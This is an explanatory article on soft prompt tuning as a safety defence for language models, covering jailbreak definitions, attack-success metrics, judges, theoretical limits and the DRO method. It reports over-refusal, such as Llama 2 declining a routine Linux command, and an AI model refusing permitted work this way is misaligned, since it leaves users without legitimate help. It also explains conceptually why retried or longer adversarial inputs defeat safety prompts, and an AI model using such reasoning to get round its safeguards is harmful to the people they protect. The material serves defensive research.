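# Prompt tuning for the safety alignment of large language models, and its limits

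## What soft prompts, safety alignment and jailbreaks are

Prompt tuning adapts a large language model to a task without changing the model's weights. Training produces a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors that is added to the model's input along with the user's text. Researchers developed the method around 2021 as an efficient way to make one model do many language tasks. Since 2024, several groups have used it for safety alignment, which here means getting a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Much of the appeal of a safety prompt is that it is a very small file that an operator can add, swap or remove in moments. It is harder to establish how much protection it gives, particularly against people who word their requests to get around it.

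### Tokens, embeddings and the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. Mistral 7B, an open model of about seven billion parameters used in the safety experiments, has 32,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023, *Mistral 7B*). The embeddings of the input pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral 7B, and in every layer the vector at each position takes in information from the positions to its left. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

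Because information flows from left to right, anything early in the input can influence everything after it. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives the example that putting "Barack" in front makes the model assign a much higher probability to "Obama" as the next word. Ordinary written prompts rely on this influence. Prompt tuning does too, but its prompts don't have to consist of words.

### How training produces a soft prompt

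The standard version comes from Google researchers Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. If the user's text x has n tokens and each embedding has d numbers, the embedded text E(x) is a table with n rows and d columns. The soft prompt P is a table with L rows and d columns. The software stacks P on top of E(x) and passes all L + n rows to the model, which processes them as it would any other input.

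Training needs examples of inputs x with desired answers y. For safety, x might be a harmful request and y a refusal. Training looks for the P that makes the desired answers most probable, which is the same as minimising the loss

Loss(P) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | P, E(x), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

summed over the tokens of the answer and over the training examples. Backpropagation, the usual procedure for training neural networks, works out how a small change to each number in P would alter the loss. The calculation runs back through all the layers of the frozen model, but only P moves.

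This procedure does not push the rows of P towards the embeddings of real tokens. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to each of their trained vectors. The words nearest to a single vector were often closely related, but the prompts made little sense when read as sequences. An operator can therefore check a soft safety prompt only by testing the model with the prompt in place, not by reading it.

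A soft prompt can be short. Lester and colleagues tried prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors on T5, a family of Google models. Most sizes of T5 needed more than one vector to do well, but going past 20 brought only marginal gains. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety method that also uses 20 vectors in total, placed after the user's text instead of before it. In a model with seven billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, a 20-vector prompt contains 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, about 0.001% of the model's parameter count. At two bytes per number, the prompt takes up about 160 kilobytes and the model 14 gigabytes.

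### Prefixes at every layer, and LoRA

Prompt tuning is a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that train very few parameters relative to the model's size. Safety papers compare soft prompts with several other methods in this family, so it helps to know how they differ.

Li and Liang's prefix-tuning also places trained vectors ahead of the text, but at every layer of the model. It trains the upper-layer vectors at the prompt positions, whereas in prompt tuning the model computes them. This gives training more direct influence over the output but requires more trained parameters, about 0.1% of the model's total in Li and Liang's main experiments. *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) applied the same design to language-understanding tasks, with 0.1% to 3% of parameters.

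Their results also show where input-only prompts are weak. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, full fine-tuning of a model with 355 million parameters reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for a prompt at the input alone and 84.8% for prompts at every layer. The gap between input-only prompts and fine-tuning closed at about ten billion parameters, which agrees with what Lester and colleagues found on T5. Many of the safety experiments use models with seven billion parameters, a little below that threshold, so a soft prompt may not work as well as retraining the weights. However, the threshold comes from older models and classification tasks, and may not apply to refusals.

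LoRA (low-rank adaptation; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the model's weights instead of its input. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then B might be 4,096 by 10 and A 10 by 4,096. Together, B and A contain 81,920 numbers, exactly as many as the 20-vector soft prompt, but they alter only one of the several matrices in each layer. A typical LoRA adapter covers many matrices and is correspondingly larger.

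After training, the operator can add BA to W once, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. A soft prompt always adds computation at run time because the model has to process the extra positions, as *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to these methods, points out. Hu and colleagues note that a prompt also uses up part of the input length. This hardly matters for a safety prompt, since 20 positions are about a quarter of one per cent of the 8,192 that Mistral 7B accepts.

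### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

Developers usually build refusal into a chat model by fine-tuning its weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on such pairs without first learning a reward. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) explains that when training includes examples of harmful requests, these procedures often produce a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

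A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-aligned model comply with a harmful request. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as finding, for a harmful goal G, a sequence of tokens P, of any length, such that a judge decides the model's answer to P fulfils G. The definition doesn't restrict what P looks like, and it makes success depend on the judge. Both features make defences harder to measure. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) still describes models trained with RLHF, DPO and related methods as vulnerable.

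### Handwritten safety prompts

The quickest remedy was to write the model an instruction, which takes no training and can be done by anyone who can send it text. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put a short reminder to behave responsibly before and after the user's request. They tested it with 58 published jailbreak prompts, each combined with 10 harmful instructions. Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 67.21% of the time without the reminder and 19.34% with it. On GPT-4 the rate fell from 20.00% to 4.65%, and on Llama-2, Meta's open model, from 14.17% to 4.97%.

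Vicuna, an open chat model whose training put little weight on safety, gained much less from the reminder, going from 86.69% without it to 69.62% with it. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder can only activate values the model has already learned in training. A comparison of four models that differ in many other ways cannot settle this, but the suggestion matters for soft prompts because they also leave the model's weights unchanged.

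Model developers wrote safety instructions too, as system prompts, which are text that an operator places before the user's conversation. Mistral 7B declined all of 175 unsafe requests when given the system prompt that Jiang and colleagues recommend for it. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, fell from 6.84 to 6.58 with that prompt and to 6.38 with the system prompt written for Llama 2. The same paper gives an example of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When asked how to kill a Linux process, a routine computer command, Llama 2 declined on ethical grounds with its safety prompt but answered correctly without it.

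Written instructions also interfere with one another. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found that system prompts collected from two public chat platforms contained 5.1 rules on average, and that models had trouble enforcing many rules reliably even without an attack. Prompt writers have to guess which wording will work, but an optimisation algorithm can search for the prompt instead.

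### Hard prompts, soft prompts and who can install them

An optimiser can search for a better sequence of real tokens, which produces a hard prompt, or train free vectors, which produces a soft prompt. A hard prompt found this way is like a handwritten one, except that it may read as gibberish. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, distinguishes the two types as discrete and continuous prompts, but the safety literature often does not. Chen and colleagues, for example, use "prompt tuning" for the optimisation of "discrete or continuous prompt parameters", and compare their soft prompts with defences of both kinds under that name.

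Soft prompts can express strictly more than hard prompts, as Li and Liang note, because every hard prompt corresponds to some table of embeddings but most tables of embeddings correspond to no text. They are also easier to train, since the optimiser can adjust each number slightly instead of swapping whole tokens. But a hard prompt is text, so people can read it and paste it into any model.

A soft prompt works only with the model it was trained for, and using it requires control over the step that converts text into embeddings. An ordinary customer of a commercial model sends text through an API, and the provider's software looks up the embeddings, so the customer can't insert vectors that match no token. Training a soft prompt requires even more access, because it uses gradients computed inside the model. Soft prompts are therefore a tool for the operator who runs the weights, either the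 developer or a company hosting an open model. They protect a model only while the operator keeps it behind a service, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without the prompt.

### Measuring a defence

The commonest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ c(f(xᵢ), b),

where the xᵢ are N test inputs aimed at a harmful behaviour b, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and c equals 1 if a classifier finds the behaviour in the answer and 0 otherwise. Papers on defences often report a safety rate instead. For Chen and colleagues this is the share of responses that do not materially help with the harmful objective. If the same judge scores the same single responses, the two figures add up to 100%. Across papers they rarely match so neatly, because judges differ and because some studies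 count an attack as successful if any one of several attempts gets through.

Neither figure means much without the over-refusal rate beside it. A model that refuses everything has a perfect safety rate and is useless.

The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate more than any other factor. Early studies used keyword matching, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. Keyword matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and flagged 64.2% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a separate model that labels requests and responses as safe or unsafe (a guard model), missed 60.9% of the real jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B, a general language model given a tailored judging prompt, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time.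 The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time, so a good language-model judge comes fairly close to a human one.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge's criteria. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that many apparent jailbreaks produce answers too vague or incoherent to be useful. Their scoring rule gives a refusal zero and any other answer the average of its ratings for specificity and convincingness, each from 0 to 1. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report that one attack on three open models succeeded in 96.0% of cases by keyword matching but in 2.7% when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. Of 50 answers they reviewed, 31 returned the request instead of answering it.

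A keyword judge can also overstate how well a learned safety prompt works. If training rewards refusal phrases, the judge will count an answer containing them as a refusal even when harmful content follows. Mazeika and colleagues test classifiers on such answers, and warn that scoring a method on the measure it was optimised for encourages gaming. They also found that changing only the permitted answer length could shift keyword-based success rates by up to 30%.

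An attack is also more likely to succeed the more times it is tried. If it has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without a jailbreak. For half the requests, the stricter judge rated at least one answer harmful. This 50% is a rough figure, because picking the worst of 100 answers magnifies the judge's mistakes and some answers were incoherent. The result is still a good reason to distrust a safety rate based on one response per request.

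Five benchmarks supply most of the test requests:

| Benchmark | Contents |
|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful requests generated by a language model; Souly and colleagues counted 24 on a single topic |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic |
| StrongREJECT | 313 forbidden requests in six categories, with the scoring rule described above |
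| XSTest | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, used to measure over-refusal |

### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

A success rate also depends on how much the attacker knew about the defence. In a static attack, the testers fix the prompts in advance, for example by using a benchmark's list of requests or a public collection of jailbreaks. The self-reminder test on ChatGPT was static. Its 58 prompts came from a website, and Xie and colleagues kept those that worked more than 20% of the time on ChatGPT without the defence. In a transferred attack, the attacker optimises an input against another model, or against the same model without its defence, and then reuses it on the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker works against the defended model itself and can look for whatever the safety prompt fails to cover.

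Chao and colleagues hold that properly evaluating a defence added at run time requires adaptive attacks, and that transferred attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. An attacker who faces the defence can reuse the old attack or search for a better one, so the worst case is at least as bad as the transferred result. If the safety rate against transferred attacks is 95%, the worst-case safety rate is therefore at most 95% and could be much lower.

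## What theory says a learned prompt can and cannot change

Testers can try only a finite number of attacks, so some researchers have looked for mathematical limits on what a prompt can do to a frozen model. In the result that bears most directly on safety prompts, *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that a trained vector placed ahead of the text can add something to a single attention layer's output, but cannot change how much weight the text's own tokens receive relative to one another in that layer. The paper studied prefix-tuning, but the limits also apply to soft prompts, because every soft prompt corresponds to a prefix made of the vectors the model would compute at the prompt's positions in each layer.

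### The calculation for one attention layer

Attention is the step in which each position takes in information from other positions. From the vector at position i, the layer computes a query qᵢ. From the vector at each position j, it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. Fixed weight matrices do all three conversions. The weight that position i gives to position j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ·kᵣ),

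leaving out a scaling constant, and the output at position i is the weighted average of the values, tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. Real models run several of these calculations side by side in each layer, called heads, and the argument applies to each head.

Now put one trained vector in front, with key k₀ and value v₀. The numerators for the user's tokens stay as they were. The denominator gains one term, exp(qᵢ·k₀), which is the same for all of them. If the prefix takes a share a of the attention, every other weight therefore shrinks by the same factor:

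new Aᵢⱼ = (1 − a) Aᵢⱼ

new tᵢ = (1 − a) tᵢ + a v₀

Suppose the user's text has three tokens whose exponentiated scores are 6, 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their values are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), the output is (2.6, 1.4). A prefix with an exponentiated score of 2.5 and a value of (0, 10) gets a weight of 2.5/12.5 = 0.2. The weights of the user's tokens drop to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, and the output becomes 0.8 × (2.6, 1.4) + 0.2 × (0, 10) = (2.08, 3.12). If later layers treat a large second number as a sign to refuse, the prefix has made refusal more likely. But the weights of the user's tokens are still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, and no prefix can make the second token outweigh the first. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

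The user's text affects the added part only through the number a. A request whose query gave the prefix a score of 10 instead of 2.5 would raise a to 0.5 and the second number to 5.7. One fixed prefix could therefore have a stronger effect on harmful requests than on harmless ones, but only if the frozen model already produces different queries for the two. A longer request reduces the prefix's share of attention. If the user's tokens had a total score of 100 instead of 10, the same prefix would get 2.4% of the attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) likewise predicts a small share when the input is long relative to the prefix. A long request may therefore weaken a safety prompt's effect, although training can offset this by giving the prefix higher-scoring keys.

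With several prefix vectors, the added part is a weighted average of their values. The weights can vary with the request, so 20 vectors could in principle push in 20 different directions. But Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes split attention among their vectors in nearly the same proportions whatever the input, so the direction of the push varied little. They suspect that attracting attention and setting the direction of the push are competing demands on each vector. In the first layer of LLaMA, a trained prefix behaved as the formula predicts.

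### Existing skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues then tested how this limit affects learning, using small transformers trained on lists of digits. One with a single layer and a single head learned to sort digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy. A trained prefix scored 0% on the descending task, because the model still gave most weight to the smallest digits first.

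A second model had learned four tasks in equal proportion: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two to every digit. Without a prefix, it picked among them at random, so it got each task right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to 90–98%. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer works out all four answers in parallel, and that the prefix selects which one the rest of the model outputs.

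Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix of ten vectors, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks learned to sort in ascending order and then add one, with 93% accuracy. The model reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurred, which none of the four tasks had required. In a four-layer version, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a 12-vector prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%, so the failure was not simply due to having too few trained parameters.

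A chat model trained to refuse resembles the four-task model more than the sorting model. It can already produce refusals, so a safety prompt only has to make them more likely when they are appropriate. Other researchers have since measured this shift inside real models. The weak effect of a written reminder on Vicuna, which had little safety training, fits this reading. A rule that depends on a distinction the model doesn't already make should be harder to add by prompt. However, large models learn so much in pretraining that few safety rules may be entirely new to them, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits they found apply to models that large.

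If a prompt leaves the model's skills intact, the model also keeps its ability to carry out harmful requests. Petrov and colleagues consider preserving skills an advantage of prompts over fine-tuning, but they also take the success of adversarial prompts as evidence that current alignment methods mask undesirable skills instead of removing them.

### Deeper layers, and prompts placed after the request

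Before the formula was used as a limit, *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) used it to compare prefixes with adapters, which are small trained layers inside the model. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a prefix as a gate and restricts the result to comparing a single layer with and without the prefix.

That restriction matters because real models have dozens of layers. By the second layer, the vectors at the user's positions already include the shift from the first, so their queries and keys have changed and the attention pattern can change too. Petrov and colleagues analyzed two attention layers with nothing in between. They found that the attention score between two positions gains terms that depend on the content of one position or the other, but the term that depends on both together is only rescaled. Fine-tuning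 can rewrite that term as well. In experiments on real language models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* found that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably, especially when longer, yet still performed badly. It concludes that fixed attention cannot be the reason for the poor performance. The digit experiments used tiny models, so they are weaker evidence about a 32-layer chat model.

The effect of a soft prompt also depends on where it is placed. Because information flows only from left to right, a soft prompt placed before the request can influence how the model represents every token of the request, but cannot take in anything from it. Its keys and values are therefore the same for every request. A soft prompt placed after the request cannot change the request's own representations, but from the second layer onwards its positions contain information from the request. Its keys and values then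 differ from one request to the next, and the push no longer has a fixed direction.

Petrov and colleagues' proof excludes prompts placed after the user's text, and they leave open whether such prompts are more powerful. The 20-vector safety prompt in *HiRoute* comes after the user's text, so the proof doesn't cover it. Li and Liang compared the two positions and found that vectors between the input and the output performed worse than a prefix. But they trained those vectors at every layer, which fixes their contents and prevents them from taking in the request, so their comparison doesn't settle the matter for soft prompts trained only at the input layer.

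### Theorems that a prompt can do anything

Other theorems seem to contradict all these limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a transformer which, given the right soft prompt, can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Lipschitz functions are a very large class, in which the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

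This result has little to do with an ordinary language model, because the proof uses a specially constructed transformer. The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, so that only finitely many functions are possible, and builds all of them into the transformer's weights. The prompt then selects one by its index. Even if inputs and outputs are pairs of numbers rounded to ten possible values each, there are 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ functions to build in. Petrov and colleagues give a smaller construction of the same type, in which a single trained vector contains the desired reply to every possible one-token request. They point out that anyone who had such a table of replies would not need a learning algorithm.

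Later proofs need smaller models. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that a prefix on one attention head can approximate any continuous function. For sequence-to-sequence functions, the proof needs a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to sequence length. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) needs only one layer and one head, but the number of prompt vectors grows exponentially with the size of the data and the precision required. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that some fixed, finite transformer can compute any computable function with the right prompt.

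Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, object that the approximation proofs rely on weights designed to make prompting work, unlike those of any model in use. They also calculate that the one-layer construction would need a prompt longer than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to store just two short examples in a model with the embedding size of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018.

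Not every universality theorem relies on designed weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that an attention layer with random, untrained weights can be prompted to approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. The prompt makes the layer estimate each output as a weighted average of known outputs, with more weight on those whose inputs are near the query. There is a trade-off among the prompt's length, the size of its numbers and the width of the model. A prompt can therefore carry a great deal of information if it is long and its numbers are large, but this situation differs from that of 20 vectors trained on refusals.

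### How much one prompt can hold

Wang and colleagues also constructed a task with two examples that a one-layer model cannot learn from a prompt of any length. This follows from the attention formula, which puts the new output on the straight line between the old output and the prompt's average value, p. If both examples end in the same token, their last positions have the same query, so p is the same point for both. To bring the first example to its target, p must lie on the line that runs from the old output through that target. It must also lie on the corresponding line for the second example. If the lines don't meet, no prompt works, however long, because its vectors still average to a single p.

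When Wang and colleagues trained prompts on tasks whose inputs share a last token, the error stopped falling beyond a certain prompt length, while LoRA brought it almost to zero. Requests to a chat model usually share a last token because the software ends each one with the same marker. An operator could avoid this obstacle by choosing a different prompt for each request, which gives a theoretical reason to try that instead of one global prompt, though the proof covers only a single layer.

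For one-layer models, Wang and colleagues also show that some sets of n examples require at least n prompt vectors, as long as n is smaller than the embedding size. A 20-vector prompt would therefore fail on some set of 21 examples. For deeper models, they show that if every layer is sufficiently insensitive to its input, no prompt can make the model produce identical output vectors for two different requests. This does not rule out a prompt that makes the model refuse both requests in the same words, because that only requires the same words to be the most probable. The condition also requires the prompt's numbers to stay small, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA 7B, those numbers kept growing during training.

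Meyer and colleagues prove a limit on what a prompt can make a transformer do, which holds for any number of layers and includes left-to-right transformers. Two prompts that are close enough together produce nearly the same outputs, so prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of distinguishable behaviours. They compare this number with the number of ways to assign outputs to k inputs. If k exceeds a constant times the prompt length divided by the length of each example, the share of assignments that some prompt can achieve shrinks exponentially as k grows. A second theorem sets an upper limit on k that holds for prompts of any length.

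*Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* gives a more optimistic estimate, in which prompt length grows roughly as the square root of the number of examples times their length. The settings differ, however, because that analysis also accounts for the number of text-generation steps, whereas Meyer and colleagues derive their bound for a single pass with embeddings of limited size.

These bounds support the claim that one short prompt cannot hold an unlimited number of unrelated rules. They do not show that a global safety prompt reaches this limit in practice. The constant in the bounds depends on how sensitive the model is to its input, and the general estimates of that sensitivity grow so fast that they are of little use for any particular model. The theorems also concern arbitrary assignments of outputs to inputs, while "refuse all of these" is a very simple one. Experiments are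 needed to determine whether a 20-vector prompt can cover five categories of harm or five hundred.

### Why a suppressed behaviour can return

The limits so far concern what a prompt's owner can achieve. The attacker also controls part of the input, and a theorem covers that part. It starts from the idea that a prompt is evidence about which kind of text comes next. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor that uses its input to infer which of its training tasks it faces. In this account, some target tasks have an optimal prompt, while others require changing the weights.

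Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply similar reasoning to bad behaviour. They write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture,

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model receives any input. Alignment training makes α small. By Bayes' rule, after a text s the odds of the ill-behaved component are

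α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

However small α is, a text that is sufficiently more probable under P₋ than under P₊ will outweigh it. Wolf and colleagues use β for the minimum average gap per sentence between the two components' log-probabilities, on text typical of P₋. They score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that P₋ scores γ or lower on average, where γ is negative. They then prove that some text of length

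(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences brings the whole model's expected score to within ε of γ, or lower.

The guaranteed length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the behaviour even rarer adds little to it. With β = 5, ε = 0.1 and α equal to one in a billion, the guaranteed length is about 4.9 sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer raises it to 6.3. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for LLaMA models on behaviours such as agreeableness and anti-immigration views. The estimates are rough because no one can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers used separately trained models instead. Picking the best-behaved of n answers raises the guaranteed length by only (ln n)/β.

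A second theorem shows that the length of the adversarial prompt needed to overcome a written safety prompt grows roughly in proportion to the safety prompt's length, so the safety prompt delays misbehaviour without ruling it out. In a test on Llama 2 13B, the default safety prompt delayed misbehaviour by about one sentence. The theorem assumes that the safety prompt is natural text typical of P₊, which a soft prompt is not. But the first theorem can still apply if we treat the frozen model and its soft prompt together as a new model, provided that this model still contains an ill-behaved component that meets the assumptions.

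Those assumptions are the most disputable part of the argument. Any distribution can be split into a mixture, so the split alone proves nothing. The result depends on two stronger conditions. P₋ must keep behaving badly whatever text comes before it, and the gap between P₋ and P₊ must persist however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues show that the result can survive a gradual shrinking of the gap, but they leave to future work how well real models fit the mixture picture. They also assume that each sentence has a true behaviour score, and they guarantee only that the next sentence is bad, not that the model will produce a long and useful harmful answer.

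An operator can also cap the length of the input, which Wolf and colleagues accept as a possible guardrail in theory. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the input and increase the amount of text an attacker needs. The theorem concerns a frozen model on its own, so it does not cover a separate guard model that blocks the answer, or methods that change the model's internal vectors while it runs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a different limit, on how well any alignment algorithm can do with a given base model and reward, but does not address worst-case inputs.

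If the theorem's assumptions hold, a safety prompt that only makes a harmful behaviour rare cannot guarantee that no input will produce it. The theorem does not predict how often attacks will succeed, though, and a defence can be useful without a guarantee. Tests on the model in question are needed to measure how much a trained prompt lowers the attack success rate, and how much of that reduction remains when attackers adapt to the prompt.

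## What safety prompts do to a model's internal representations

If a prompt mostly brings out behaviour that a model has already learned, a safety prompt should make refusal more likely without making the model better at recognising harm. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in the internal representations of eight chat models, then used their findings to train soft safety prompts. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, the paper that reports this research, is the starting point for work on soft prompts for refusal.

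### How written safety prompts move a request

Zheng and colleagues compared two explanations of why written safety prompts work. The first is that models struggle to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the prompt helps them do so. The second is that models can already tell them apart but comply with harmful requests anyway, and the prompt just makes refusal more likely.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write pairs of harmful and harmless "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as disposing of evidence after a crime and disposing of recyclable materials. They discarded pairs if GPT-3.5 refused to answer the harmless question, checked the rest by hand and matched the lengths. This left 100 harmful questions averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8, so differences in length or format could not explain differences in the models' internal representations.

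All eight models had about seven billion parameters. Each model answered every question 20 times without a safety prompt and 20 times with each of three written prompts: Llama 2's official prompt, a shortened version of it, and Mistral's. Llama Guard classified the answers to harmful questions, and keyword matching detected refusals of harmless questions.

The researchers also recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last input position, which is the vector the model uses to pick the first token of its answer. Each vector has thousands of numbers, so they plotted the vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.

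In the plots, harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without any safety prompt, and adding one did not make the separation noticeably clearer. The three prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually with some movement towards the region where the model refused more often. This supports the second explanation. The models' answers changed accordingly:

| Model | Harmful questions answered, without → with Llama 2's prompt | Harmless questions refused, without → with Llama 2's prompt |
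|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% → 0% | 4% → 21% |
| Code Llama | 4% → 1% | 6% → 20% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 65% → 20% | 0% → 5% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% → 12% | 0% → 2% |

These percentages appear to count a question if at least one of its 20 answers went wrong. With the prompt, OpenChat 3.5 complied in 15 of 2,000 answers to harmful questions, and Llama 2 refused in 112 of 2,000 answers to harmless ones. A user who asks once would therefore see far fewer errors than the table suggests, but one who keeps retrying would see about as many.

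This study gave the first empirical reason to expect problems from a single global prompt. If a prompt pushes every request towards refusal strongly enough to stop the last harmful answers, it will also make the model refuse some harmless requests that were already close to refusal. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to these questions even without the prompt, so the prompt could only add false refusals. The wording of a written prompt also mattered a great deal. With the shortened prompt, Mistral 7B v0.1 still answered 55% of the harmful questions.

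### How DRO trains a prompt

Zheng and colleagues' method, directed representation optimisation (DRO), still produces one global prompt, but trains it to move the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests in opposite directions. This is possible in principle because the frozen model already represents the two kinds of request differently.

DRO first estimates a refusal direction. It takes the hidden states of the 200 questions, without a prompt and with each of the three written prompts, and reduces each state x to its first four principal components, g(x). A logistic regression then predicts from these four numbers how often the model refused:

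f(x) = w · g(x) + b

The score f(x) is the log-odds of refusal. DRO's refusal direction is the direction of the vector w, along which the score rises fastest.

Next, DRO copies the embeddings of a written safety prompt and uses them as the starting values of the soft prompt. For each question, training compares the refusal score under the trained prompt with the score under the original written prompt. If Δ is the new score minus the old one, the loss is

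L_r = − l log σ(Δ) − (1 − l) log(1 − σ(Δ)),

where l is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). At the start Δ is zero, so every question has a loss of about 0.69. Raising a harmful question's score by 2 lowers its loss to 0.13. The same rise on a harmless question increases its loss to 2.13, so training has to move that question the other way.

A second term, L_h, has the same form but uses a regression fitted to whether the question is harmful instead of how often the model refused it. It is meant to keep the two kinds of question distinguishable. A third term protects the rest of the hidden state. The first two terms concern only four dimensions out of several thousand, so training could damage the others without affecting either loss. DRO therefore penalises movement outside the four components:

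L_U = ‖Uᵀ(x_θ − x₀)‖² / n

Here x_θ and x₀ are the hidden states under the trained and original prompts, the columns of U span the remaining dimensions, and n is the length of the hidden state. The full loss is L_r + L_h + 0.001 L_U.

Once DRO has estimated the directions, it needs only a "harmful" or "harmless" label for each question, not a desired answer. Training took 160 steps on the 200 questions. The loss acts on the state from which the model chooses its first answer token, so it mainly rewards a state that leads into a refusal and does not measure what the model writes after that.

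### Results, jailbreak tests and ablations

Zheng and colleagues tested the prompts on the first 100 requests in AdvBench and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions covering ten kinds of intent. They measured general quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives averages over the eight models, and both trained versions in it started from Llama 2's prompt.

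| Prompt | AdvBench compliance | MaliciousInstruct compliance | AdvBench compliance under jailbreak | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 46.9% | 54.1% | 65.9% |
| Written | 10.3% | 9.8% | 13.3% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 6.8% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
| DRO | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 63.5% |

Most of the improvement over the written prompt on AdvBench came from one model, Mistral 7B v0.1, whose compliance fell from 62% to 6%. The written prompt already worked well on the other seven models, and their average compliance fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. The gains on MaliciousInstruct were spread more evenly across the models.

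DRO also reduced over-refusal. On 100 new harmless questions, the average refusal rate fell from 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0%, and Llama 2's fell from 19% to 5%. A single global prompt can therefore reduce both kinds of error, at least on simple requests. The evidence is weaker for over-refusal, however, because the new harmless questions came from the same procedure as the training questions, while the harmful test sets differed from the training data in content and format.

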